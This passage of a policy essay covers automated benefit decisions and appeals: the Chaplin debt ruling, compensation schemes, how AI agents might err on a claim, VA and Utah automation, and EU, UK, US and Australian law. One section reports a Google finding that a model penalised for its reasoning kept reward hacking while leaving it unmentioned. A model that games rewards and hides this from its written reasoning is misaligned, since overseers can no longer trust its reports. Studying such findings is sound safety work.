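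The third judge, Kennett, thought each fortnight had one correct entitlement, which could not change just because someone had lost a document. If officials could not show that they had overpaid a person in a particular fortnight, they should not demand the money back.

In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*, decided on 17 June 2026, the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for the department. When officials know that a person received income before 7 December 2020 but cannot establish when the person earned it, they must count it in the fortnight the person received it.

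The ruling is about how to recalculate a debt and does not make the old practice lawful. University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) explained after the Federal Court judgment that the courts did not have to decide whether apportionment was lawful, because the department had already conceded that it was unlawful from at least 2003.

The High Court settled the legal question, but there is still a case for changing who loses out when records are missing. The department could have demanded Chaplin's records in 2014 but did not ask for them until 2019. Victoria Legal Aid represented him, and its *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) called for a six-year limit on pursuing debts, which the royal commission had also recommended. The limit would remove many of the oldest cases, but if it ran from the date of payment it would not have helped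 Chaplin, whose debt was about five years old.

### Making the old debts valid

Australia's Parliament changed the law before the High Court ruled. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* came into force on 5 December 2025 and treats a past decision as never having been invalid merely because it relied on apportionment. The Act excludes Robodebt, and people with an existing claim under general law, rather than social security law, can still bring it in the Federal Court.

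The Act also sets the method for recalculating old income. Officials must assign income to the fortnight when the person earned it, if they know that fortnight. If they know only the pay period, they must use apportionment. They may use the receipt method only if they know neither. The receipt method, which the High Court accepted, was therefore already a last resort, and a recalculation from payslips like Chaplin's would use apportionment.

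In return, people can apply for a payment of up to A$600 for each eligible debt, as the department's secretary, Michael Lye, confirmed after the judgment. According to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), the scheme covers debts from September 2003 to December 2020, and applications close on 29 January 2027.

The government's case for validating the debts is mostly practical. Staff would have to examine 5.5 million files by hand, and many of the employers' records no longer exist. About a third of the affected people would find they owed more. Cancelling all the debts would mean refunding around A$4 billion, much of it to people who had been overpaid, while people with other kinds of debt would still have to pay. It would also take staff away from current claims.

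The principled objection is that the state broke its own law for at least 17 years and then rewrote it in its own favour while Chaplin's appeal was pending. The High Court had agreed to hear the case less than three weeks before the bill passed. A government that can do this has less reason to fix an error early, because the longer it waits, the more records disappear and the stronger the practical argument for rewriting the law becomes.

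Rudge and O'Donovan also point out that the Act has no procedure for reopening criminal convictions. Prosecutors have confirmed that apportionment affected the debts of 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023. Anyone who accepts a payment must also release the government from liability, which Rudge and O'Donovan think might prevent a criminal appeal.

They consider the payments inadequate for most debts. The sampling suggests otherwise, at least for the calculation error, because the smallest payment is A$200 and the typical change was under A$100. But the sample compared one approximation with another, and Services Australia did not ask employers or banks when people had worked, so the real errors may have been larger. The payments will also fall well short for anyone with an unusually large error.

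Validation is easiest to defend for small debts repaid long ago, where recalculating might cost more than the sum in dispute. It is harder to defend for the 148,000 debts still outstanding, which average A$7,880. The department could have paused these for longer and investigated the largest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had suggested in 2023 that the government consider cancelling debts on a large scale instead of recalculating more than 100,000 of them.

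The decision to make people apply is also open to criticism. Nearly half of the potentially affected debts belong to people who still receive a benefit. Services Australia has their bank details and could have paid them automatically, as it did with the Robodebt refunds. Automatic payment would have given some people money for debts that income apportionment had not affected. But because people have to apply, many others will probably miss the deadline, having never heard of apportionment.

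### Compensation in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government promised in December 2020 to pay €30,000 to each parent whom the tax authority had wronged in the childcare benefits affair. Parents had to register, and officials made a quick first check of each case. A repayment demand of as little as €1,500 could be enough to qualify, and parents who qualified received the €30,000 whatever they had lost. The government also paused debt collection against these parents, so that the money would not go straight to their creditors, and later cancelled or paid off many of their debts.

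Every parent could still have a full assessment after the quick payment, and those with larger losses could then apply to a separate committee. Around 70,000 parents came forward, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The government first set aside roughly €500 million, but the budgeted cost later rose to more than ten times that.

Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose advice to compensate families was not followed in 2017, became the minister responsible for the operation in December 2024. The following month, an official committee led by Chris van Dam, who had also chaired the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, found the operation too slow and complicated. It recommended a simpler procedure for the remaining claims, with more use of standard amounts.

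Britain divided the victims of the Horizon scandal among several schemes according to their legal history. In 2020 the Post Office opened a scheme, which it ran itself, for sub-postmasters who had covered false shortfalls but had neither sued nor been convicted. The 555 people who had sued the Post Office lost most of their £57.75 million settlement to legal and funding costs, and the government opened a separate scheme for them in 2023. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions without requiring individual appeals.

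The government then introduced fixed offers to speed up payment. People without convictions could take £75,000, and those whose convictions had been quashed could take £600,000. Anyone who thought their losses were greater could ask for an assessment instead. By June 2025 the schemes had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people.

Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry into Horizon, reported on compensation in July 2025. He found that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been needlessly adversarial in their first offers on the difficult and larger claims, and that this had lowered settlements. He recommended that the government pay for legal advice for people in the Post Office's own scheme, many of whom had applied without a lawyer.

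### Standard payments and individual assessment

The schemes differ in what people must do and in whether a quick payment ends the claim.

| | What the person must do | Standard payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Nothing, or confirm bank details | The sum they had repaid | None |
| Robodebt settlement of 2026 | Register | A$350 to A$1,750 (proposed) | Instead of the standard payment |
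| Income apportionment | Apply | Up to A$600 per debt | None in the scheme, though some can sue |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Register | €30,000 | As well as the standard payment |
| Horizon | Apply in most cases | £75,000 or £600,000 | Instead of the standard payment |

An example with invented numbers shows why the last column matters. Of 100 people, 90 have lost 1,000 each and 10 have lost 50,000 each, a total of 590,000. Assessing a claim costs 3,000.

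| Approach | Paid to claimants | Cost of assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everyone | 590,000 | 300,000 | 890,000 |
| Pay everyone 5,900 | 590,000 | 0 | 590,000 |
| Offer 2,000 or an assessment | 680,000 | 30,000 | 710,000 |
| Pay 2,000 at once and assess everyone | 680,000 | 300,000 | 980,000 |

The flat payment is the cheapest, but it gives 90 people almost six times what they lost and leaves the other 10 short by 44,100 each. With a choice, nobody receives less than they lost, and only 10 claims need an assessment. The approach in the final row, which resembles the Dutch one, pays people quickly but costs the most, because the quick payment doesn't shorten the queue for assessment.

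Offering a choice between a fixed payment and an individual one works only if people can judge their losses and afford to wait. Someone who has lost 50,000 but is behind on the rent may take a fixed payment of 2,000. The Robodebt settlement has this problem, since a fixed payment may arrive more than a year before an individual one. Free legal advice would help people judge what their claim is worth, and an early part-payment would help those with strong evidence of a large loss to wait.

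If the standard payment is too low, many people with ordinary losses will ask for an assessment. A payment as generous as the Dutch €30,000 will attract many more applicants, and officials will have to check more carefully who qualifies.

An agency can return money it took unlawfully without any of this, because its own records should show how much each person paid. The Robodebt refunds were slow to start mainly because the system had not recorded how it calculated each debt. Manthorpe concluded that a reliable marker on each file would have spared staff much of the manual search and reduced the harm to the people affected.

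## What changes when an AI agent makes the decision

Robodebt calculated every averaged debt the same way, so anyone who understood one file could check the next, whereas an AI agent may reach its answer differently in each case.

### One benefit claim, five steps

Suppose Dana, a cleaner, gets a benefit that stops in any month when she earns more than $1,000. In March she earns $940. Her employer also reimburses her $120 for bus fares, which the rules do not count as earnings, so it pays her $1,060 in total. She is still entitled to the benefit. An AI agent reviews her claim overnight.

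| Step | What the agent does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads documents | Reads a photo of Dana's payslip | It takes the total of $1,060 as her wages |
| Queries records | Looks up what her employer reported to the tax office | The report also gives $1,060, because it comes from the same payroll |
| Messages the claimant | Asks Dana whether her employer paid her $1,060 in March | She truthfully answers yes |
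| Judges eligibility | Compares $1,060 with the limit | It finds the guidance on the limit but not the page about refunded expenses |
| Acts | Stops the benefit | It also stops a housing supplement that has a higher limit |

The agency stopped the payments at the last step, but the misread payslip had largely determined the outcome at the start. Several parties also contributed to the decision. One company trained the model, another built the agent, agency staff wrote the agent's instructions and gave it the power to stop payments, and Dana supplied an answer that counted against her.

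If Dana appeals, the reviewer may see only a summary stating that she confirmed earnings of $1,060, which is over the limit. The summary looks sound, and the reviewer will find the mistake only by opening the payslip.

Small error rates also add up. If each of the five steps is correct 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are correct in only about 90 per cent of cases. Later steps may catch some errors, but in Dana's case they seemed to confirm the first error.

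With so many parties involved, each can blame another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people had challenged an AI system or its use. Denying responsibility was one of six ways organisations responded, and the outcome depended partly on whether people could trace the harm to someone. The paper advises challengers to work out early which companies supplied what, which Dana could hardly do from a letter about her benefit.

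### A rerun may give a different answer

Robodebt's formula would have produced the same A$2,925 debt every time anyone ran it. A language model usually chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so the same file can lead to different results. An agent adds to the variation because a slightly different search at one step can turn up different documents for the next. Suppliers also update and retire their models, so the version that handled a case may no longer be available by the time a tribunal hears it.

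Rerunning the agent on the same file is therefore a poor form of appeal. Suppose it would stop Dana's benefit in six out of ten runs. One rerun gives her a 40 per cent chance of getting the money back, and three give her a 78 per cent chance that at least one will go her way, without anyone looking at the bus fares. Someone not entitled to the benefit could also win by asking for enough reruns.

Variation in an agent's decisions also makes a fault harder to confirm. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses fixed-rule software to grant some claims from the families of veterans who died of service-related conditions. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) notes that a defect in such rules will keep recurring. The auditors checked 20 recent decisions to see whether earlier problems had persisted, and found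 similar errors. If an agent made a particular mistake in 3 per cent of files, a sample of 20 would have a 54 per cent chance of missing it.

If an agency runs the agent ten times on one file and the results differ, the case is probably a close one and a person should look at it. Agreement is less informative, since all ten runs might misread the payslip in the same way.

### Written reasoning can leave out what mattered

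Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not mention what drove the result. An agency that uses the text as the reasons for its decision may therefore omit the real ones.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model of that name, gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google was looking at "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. The training had accidentally penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

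- Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

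The percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent's reasons for stopping a benefit would be incomplete, because the run involved shortcuts in training tasks. But even at the start of the run, the written reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine, so it would not be a full account even without the penalty.

Officials' reasons can be incomplete too, but an agent has the advantage that a reviewer can test it. The reviewer could run Dana's file 20 times as it stands and 20 times without the bus fares. If the benefit stops in 12 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the fares made the difference, whether or not the written reasoning mentions them. This test works only if the agency has kept the file and can still run the same version of the agent.

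### An AI reviewer may make the same mistake

An agency with a long queue of appeals might have a second model check the first model's decisions. This helps less if the two models tend to fail on the same cases.

If the first model wrongly refuses 100 claims, a reviewer that misses a random 10 per cent of those errors leaves 10 people wrongly refused. A reviewer that shares half of the first model's mistakes leaves at least 50.

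Recent measurements suggest that models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

The 87 per cent covers only questions that the models got wrong, so it does not measure how often a second model would catch a mistake. A vote among 15 models is a better guide. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right on 90.5 per cent of the questions. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one to trust.

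A reviewing model from a different company may still make the same errors as the agent that made the decision. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one test collection, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

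A smaller exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), gave 46 hard science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got six of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, but there were too few such cases for a statistically significant result.

These were exam questions, and every model saw the same text, whereas an appeal can add new information. If Dana explains that $120 of the payment was for bus fares, a second model may well correct the first model's decision, and the first model might correct it too. AI review is most worrying when the model only rereads the old file, without hearing from her.

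### One fault in many organisations

Dana's landlord, her bank and the local council might all use the same model to read payslips. If it counts refunded bus fares as wages, all three may make wrong decisions about her, even though they appear unrelated.

Suppose three organisations use unrelated systems, each of which wrongly refuses 5 per cent of applicants. The chance that all three wrongly refuse the same person is 1 in 8,000. If they share a model and the same fault causes every wrongful refusal, the chance is 1 in 20. Someone turned down everywhere may start to believe that the refusals are right.

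The fault is harder to spot from complaints, because each organisation sees only the complaints it receives. If a hundred organisations received one complaint each, each could treat it as an isolated mistake. The company that supplies the model is better placed to see the pattern and could correct the fault for everyone at once, but only if the organisations pass the complaints on.

### What agents could make easier

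Agents could also improve appeals. The software around an agent can log every document the agent opens, every search it runs and every command it sends. Few human officials leave such a detailed record. The log is also more reliable than the model's written reasoning, because the software records the agent's actions directly. In Dana's case, the log would show that the agent never opened the guidance on refunded expenses.

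An agent can explain a decision in the claimant's own language and answer follow-up questions at any hour. It could have told the Michigan claimants whose calls went unanswered what they were accused of and when they had to appeal by, although a wrong deadline would have seriously harmed them.

The largest benefit may be in finding similar cases. Agents could read every tribunal decision, which Robodebt's appeals branch could not do, and pick out those that cast doubt on a method. After Dana's appeal, an agent could also search all stopped-benefit cases for refunded expenses and reopen the affected ones at little cost.

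Staff would have to check a sample of the files the search left out, because a model that misread Dana's payslip may misread similar payslips. The search will also happen only if someone in the agency wants it.

### Automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

VA's automation is mostly simpler than Dana's agent. Government Executive (2026) reports that the department's 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI. Twenty-eight involved processing government benefits, and most of those were not yet in use.

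The best-known tool in use is Automated Decision Support, which handles part of the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) work on disability claims. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, it searches a veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and summarizes it. A staff member then decides the claim. VA has extended the tool to more than 170 diagnostic codes.

Even when staff make the decision, the tool's summary can still cause errors, because an official may never see a medical report that the tool missed. Auditors found in 2023 that the tool had overlooked relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA made changes, and the auditors accepted its progress in December 2025, but complaints have continued. In July 2026 a member of Congress said that VA employees were reporting incorrect information from claims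 technologies (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). That November, employees said that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can cause benefits to be delayed or denied (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*).

By VA's own figures, however, about 83 per cent of claims are free of errors, up from a low of around 79 per cent in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. An audit director in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors find more errors than VA does because VA uses a limited checklist. These figures don't isolate the effect of the tool, because VA had also hired thousands of new staff, imposed overtime and pressed employees to work faster. A lawyer for veterans said that some employees had an incentive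 to approve whatever the AI produced.

The system for survivors' claims does make decisions, but only favourable ones. It grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes the letter without human involvement if a claim meets all of the system's rules, and staff handle all other claims. The inspector general estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions had a legal or procedural fault, either in the decision itself or in the letter. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2 per cent involved improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more.

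Appeals would have been a poor way to find these faults, because people who have just received a benefit rarely challenge the decision. VA's internal checks missed the faults because its checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had extracted data correctly and followed its own rules, not whether the result met the legal requirements. Checks in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework missed faults for much the same reason.

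VA may soon automate more of the judgment in disability claims. Thomas (2026) told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that the department expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication", and warned that the technology's opacity could make errors hard to detect. VA has indefinitely paused another project that would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve.

A veteran who disagrees with a decision can file a supplemental claim with new evidence, ask a more senior employee to review the existing file, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and then to a court. The decision letter must summarise the evidence VA considered, so a veteran may notice that a medical report is missing. But the veteran cannot tell from the omission whether the tool or the official overlooked the report, and a successful appeal could correct the rating without anyone examining the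 tool.

### AI prescribing in Utah

A pilot in Utah comes closer to an agent that makes its own decisions. The state has authorised the company Nolla Health to let an AI system diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. The system cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of oversight for this type of pilot:

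- Two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
- Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the event, once they have agreed with the AI in at least 95 per cent of cases and it has never missed a rule requiring it to stop.
- Doctors check a sample of at least 10 per cent each month, and review every reported adverse event.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a different schedule for Nolla, with approval in advance for the first 100 patients, later review up to the 500th, and weekly samples after that.

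As the doctors check fewer cases, the pilot relies more on patients to report problems. If a fault affects five patients in a month, a 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. A patient with a bad rash will probably complain, but one whose cream does nothing may stop using it, and one the system wrongly turned away may assume the decision was right.

Patients can challenge the AI mainly by asking for a doctor, whom they can consult for free by video or phone at any time, without giving a reason. This is better than many appeals because the doctor can make a fresh decision straight away and ask questions that the AI did not. Patients can also complain to the state's AI office, the licensing division or the consumer protection division, depending on the problem. The AI office says that patients keep their usual rights to sue for malpractice and that every prescription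 carries a licensed doctor's name.

None of these routes guarantees that one patient's complaint leads to a check of similar cases, but the pilot's reporting rules could prompt such a check. Nolla must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports that include complaints and how often doctors disagreed with the AI. After a severe adverse event, doctors must again approve all the AI's decisions in advance.

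Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier state pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has also tightened the pilot's terms. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines.

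| | VA survivors' claims | VA disability claims | Nolla acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Fixed rules | Machine learning that finds evidence | AI that diagnoses and prescribes |
| Who decides | Software grants some claims, staff decide the rest | Staff | AI, with doctors checking before or after |
| Main challenge | Review by VA, then the appeals board and a court | Review by VA, then the appeals board and a court | Consultation with a doctor |

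### Appeals written with AI

People affected by a decision can use AI too. The War Horse describes Chip, an 80-year-old Vietnam veteran with cancer and post-traumatic stress disorder, who gave ChatGPT his symptoms, asked it to write the narrative for a supplemental claim, and proofread the result several times. Six weeks later VA gave him a 100 per cent disability rating, worth an extra $2,000 a month.

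He might have won with a letter he wrote himself. There is little data on how many people use AI to appeal or how often they succeed, so AI's effect on appeals in general is uncertain.

AI could help people find grounds for an appeal as well as write the letter. Using a chatbot with access to the current statute, people might have discovered that cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework followed an outdated rule. Dana could also have used it to learn that refunded bus fares do not count as earnings, but it could not have recovered a payslip that she had thrown away.

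It might also give bad advice. Even the best model in the Colombian test got almost one legal question in ten wrong. Because models share errors, thousands of people could send in professional-looking letters that make the same mistaken argument.

Whether easier appeals correct more errors depends on who starts appealing and how many cases reviewers can hear. The table adds two invented scenarios, in which AI makes appealing easier, to the earlier model of an agency that makes 100,000 decisions, 20,000 of them wrong. Reviewers still overturn 90 per cent of the wrong decisions they hear. In the last column, they have time for only 560 cases, the same number as before, and choose them at random.

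| | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Errors corrected if reviewers hear every appeal | Errors corrected if they hear 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 160 | 360 | 360 |
| Five times as many of both | 2,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 360 |
| Five times as many against wrong decisions, 20 times as many against right ones | 2,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 194 |

When appeals are easier to file, the agency corrects five times as many errors in both scenarios, provided it has enough reviewers. If it doesn't add reviewers, the extra appeals at best lengthen the queue. If AI mainly encourages appeals from people whose cases were decided correctly, those appeals crowd out valid ones, and the agency corrects fewer errors than before.

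An agency could instead tell its reviewers to work faster. In the middle row, reviewers would have to become much less accurate before the extra appeals did more harm than good. They could hear all 2,800 cases, miss half of the wrong decisions, and still correct 1,000 errors. But hurried reviewers may also reject good evidence or overturn correct decisions.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals offers some evidence of what happens when reviewers are rushed, although the pressure there came from higher quotas, not AI-written appeals. In a survey reported by NOTUS, about 97 per cent of the board's attorneys said the quotas had made errors more likely, and 93 per cent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The attorneys' union commissioned the survey and had an interest in the result, but a reviewer without time to read the file is unlikely to find what the first official missed.

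More appeals could still make faults easier to detect. Suppose a fault affects 100 people. If 2 per cent of them appeal, the agency can expect two letters, which staff may treat as unrelated. If 10 per cent appeal, it can expect ten, and someone may notice that they all mention bus fares. An agency could use AI to group appeals by the mistake they allege, so a reviewer can settle the shared question once and apply the answer to everyone. A person should read some of the letters in every group, because the model that sorts them may miss the same mistakes as the model that made the decisions.

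## What the law requires today

Suppose the agency in the earlier example now requires an official to approve the AI agent's recommendations before they take effect. The agent still counts Dana's refunded bus fares as wages and recommends refusing further payment of her benefit. The official handles 300 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 90 seconds, and approves this one without opening the payslip.

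Dana's legal position depends on where she lives and, in several jurisdictions, on what the official did in those 90 seconds. She would want to know that an AI system was involved and why it classified her income as too high. She would also want a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision, and a stay so that her payments continued during the review.

The power to reverse a decision comes mostly from older laws that are not about AI. People who are refused a public benefit can usually appeal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A British claimant, for example, can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can award the benefit itself. Newer laws on automated decisions mainly add requirements for notice and explanations. These laws matter more when a bank or a landlord turns someone down, because there is usually no tribunal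 for those decisions.

### The European rule on "solely" automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A benefit agency would normally rely on an authorising law, and the GDPR leaves the details of the safeguards to that law, so Dana's right to a human review would vary by country.

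A decision can still fall under Article 22 after an official signs it. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and makes more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The official's 90 seconds look symbolic too, but Dana would have to find out about them before using them to challenge the decision.

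The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA would not have to. By the same logic, the agent's recommendation may already be the decision about Dana, whatever the official did afterwards. A court might treat her case differently, though, because SCHUFA was separate from the lenders, while Dana's agency controls both the agent and the official.

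In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A woman had been refused a phone contract because an algorithm rated her too poor a credit risk, and the company behind the algorithm cited trade secrets when she asked how it worked. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the consumer federation BEUC, the court required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles used to reach the actual result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation would probably expose the mistake in Dana's case, because she would learn that the agent had used earnings of $1,060 and that $940 would have kept her benefit. A company that claims trade secrecy must show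 the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign network EDRi, reported that the first compromise text among member states appeared to drop this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the governments had agreed their position by 22 October 2026 but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new text and it takes effect.

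### An explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, covers decisions that Article 22 may miss. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person approves it. Anyone who thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

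The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A supplier can decide for itself that a system is exempt because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". It might want to claim this exemption for the part of Dana's agent that reads payslips. But the draft guidelines also treat linked AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision, so that part would count together with the rest.

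Article 86 gives her only a right to an explanation. It does not require the agency to reconsider or reverse the decision, or to keep paying her. She can also complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that polices unsafe products. The authority could act against the system, but it does not decide benefit claims. BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the two rights, so that the explanation contains enough for someone to recognise a breach of the Act and report it. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked.

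The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the high-risk rules had started to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date for the rest of the Act remained 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change Article 86.

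The postponed rules include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. On paper, Dana has had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the agency does not have to tell her that such a system is involved until 16 months after that date.

Even the right to an explanation is uncertain for now. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed parts of the Act, so an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A separate provision exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Someone whose benefit has just stopped is poorly placed to test these arguments in court. A court might reject both because the legislators did not change Article 86's start date. It might also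 decide that replacing the model inside an agent is a significant change.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

If Dana found her cleaning jobs through an app, she would have much better protection against the app than against the benefit agency. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions that automated systems make or support, so her rights are no weaker when a person signs off on the decision. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

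Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person to discuss it with the worker. A worker who asks for a review must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, by changing the system or no longer using it if necessary.

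The directive does not require the platform to keep her account open during the review, so she could lose two weeks' work. If a country misses the deadline, its workers may have to wait for most of these rights, because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

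These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The phrase is clearer than "solely", and an official who never opened the payslip would have trouble showing meaningful involvement. But a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and an agency that thinks its officials are meaningfully involved will not offer the safeguards.

The government justified the change by arguing that the old rule deterred organisations from useful automation and left them unsure what they could do. That argument is reasonable for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a small insurance quote, but weaker for a stopped benefit. Dana could still ask for reconsideration and go to the tribunal, but neither step would generally restart her payments while she waited.

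### A federal appeal rule that agencies can waive

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells US federal agencies how to use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Dana's case would qualify, because the official relied almost entirely on the AI's output. Agencies must offer people affected by such decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and may use their existing appeal procedures to do so.

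Agencies had a year to bring each AI system into compliance or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office. Waivers are allowed because a rule written for every agency will sometimes fit badly. But a waiver could also remove human review from a system whose errors only the people affected can see.

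The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that had also told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision. Without that notice, someone like Dana may not know to ask in her appeal how software read her payslip. She would struggle to enforce the memorandum in court because it is an instruction to agencies, not a statute. It also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system. Her best protection would probably be the Constitution. If her benefit depended on financial need, *Goldberg v. Kelly* would entitle her to a hearing before the payments stopped.

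### Australia's response to the royal commission

Recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt royal commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear path to review. The government accepted the recommendation in November 2023, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) specifically promised to "consider opportunities for legislative reform". Agreeing to consider reform commits the government to very little, although elsewhere in the response it said it had committed to developing such a framework. The government wanted the law to be clear while keeping the speed and savings of automation.

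The response also promised two privacy reforms. Organisations would have to describe in their privacy policies the personal information they use in significant automated decisions, and individuals could request meaningful information about how such decisions are made. Parliament enacted the first reform in December 2024, and it takes effect on 10 December 2026. It covers programs that make a decision and those that contribute substantially and directly to one. But a general statement in a privacy policy would not tell Dana that an agent had handled her file, and the 2024 Act did not include the right to request information.

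Official guidance goes further than the legislation. The Australian Government's *Contestability*, part of the guidance for a pilot of its AI assurance framework, advises agencies to notify people whenever AI "materially influenced" an action with a significant effect on them. This applies even when the system only recommended a decision to an official, as Dana's agent did. The notice should explain how to challenge the action. Agencies should also ensure that using AI does not limit anyone's normal review rights, and that a staff member can answer a tribunal's questions about what the system did. This is good advice, but agencies have no legal duty to follow it. The guidance describes the general legal framework as still under development.

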